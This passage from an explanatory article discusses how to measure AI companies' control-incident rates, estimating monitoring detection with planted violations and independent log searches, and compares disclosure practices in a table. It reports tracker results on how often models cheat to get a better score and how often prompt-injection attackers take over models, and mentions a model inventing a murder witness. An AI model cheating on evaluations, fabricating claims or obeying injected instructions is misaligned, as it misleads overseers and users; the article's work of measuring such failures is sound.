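Companies would first have to count the same thing. The October definition of a control incident is a start, but companies would need to interpret "significant" in the same way and report severe and trivial cases separately. They would also have to publish how much work their agents did. Company B could be the safer of the two if its agents did ten times as much work, because 200 failures in 10 million tasks is a lower rate than 100 failures in 1 million.

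The share detected is harder to establish, but an auditor could estimate it by secretly planting known violations in the logs. If the company's monitoring flagged 20 out of 50, it would probably detect about 40 percent of similar failures. Two teams could also search the same records independently. Suppose the first finds 60 incidents, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, which suggests that it found about 60 percent of all incidents and that the total is about 100. Both methods probably overestimate the share detected, because subtle failures are harder to plant and both teams may miss the same ones.

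To measure what share of its incidents a company discloses, an outsider would have to compare the company's internal incident log with its public reports. A fixed rule on what companies must publish would also help.

Common tests avoid most of these difficulties, because differences in detection and disclosure largely disappear when one outside body runs the same tests on every model, records every failure and publishes all the results. Gray Swan, which also ran one of the tests in OpenAI's Astra card, launched a tracker of this kind in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. One measures how often models cheat to get a better score. The rates were 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's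 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google came first in the other benchmark, which measures resistance to prompt injection. Within 15 attempts, attackers took over its Gemini 4 Argon model 2.3 percent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 percent of the time. So even with good measurements, a company's ranking depends on the type of failure measured and which of its models the tester chooses.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. A tracker also can't replace incident reports, because it only measures how models behave in situations the testers thought of. It could miss failures that few testers would anticipate, such as a model inventing a murder witness.

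### Which company discloses what

In the table below, "checked" means an outside body has audited, reviewed or tested at least part of what the company disclosed, or has published its own findings with the company's cooperation.

| Company | Training compute or cost of a named model | Compute spending in accounts | Energy or emissions | Safety tests | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Absent | Absent (audited figures leaked) | Self-reported, no method | Checked in part | Checked in part |
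| Anthropic | Absent | Checked for 2025, self-reported for 2026 | Absent | Checked in part | Self-reported, with two cases confirmed by those affected |
| Google DeepMind | Absent | Absent (combined with Alphabet's) | Self-reported, with method | Checked in part | Absent before press reports |
| Meta | Self-reported | Absent (combined with the rest of Meta's) | Self-reported, training emissions only | Checked in part | Self-reported, late |
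| xAI | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Self-reported, with gaps | Self-reported (Grok's posts) |
| DeepSeek | Self-reported | Absent | Absent | Mostly absent | Absent |
| Mistral | Absent | Absent | Checked (emissions) | Absent | Absent |

The entry for xAI's accounts is unclear because the company is now part of SpaceX, whose accounts may not show xAI's compute spending separately. "Checked in part" covers very different levels of scrutiny. For OpenAI's incidents it refers mainly to one investigation of one breach, while for Meta's safety tests it refers to METR's access to internal models.

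The two columns on failures may soon change. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows "at least some form of embedded evaluators". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most capable models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.
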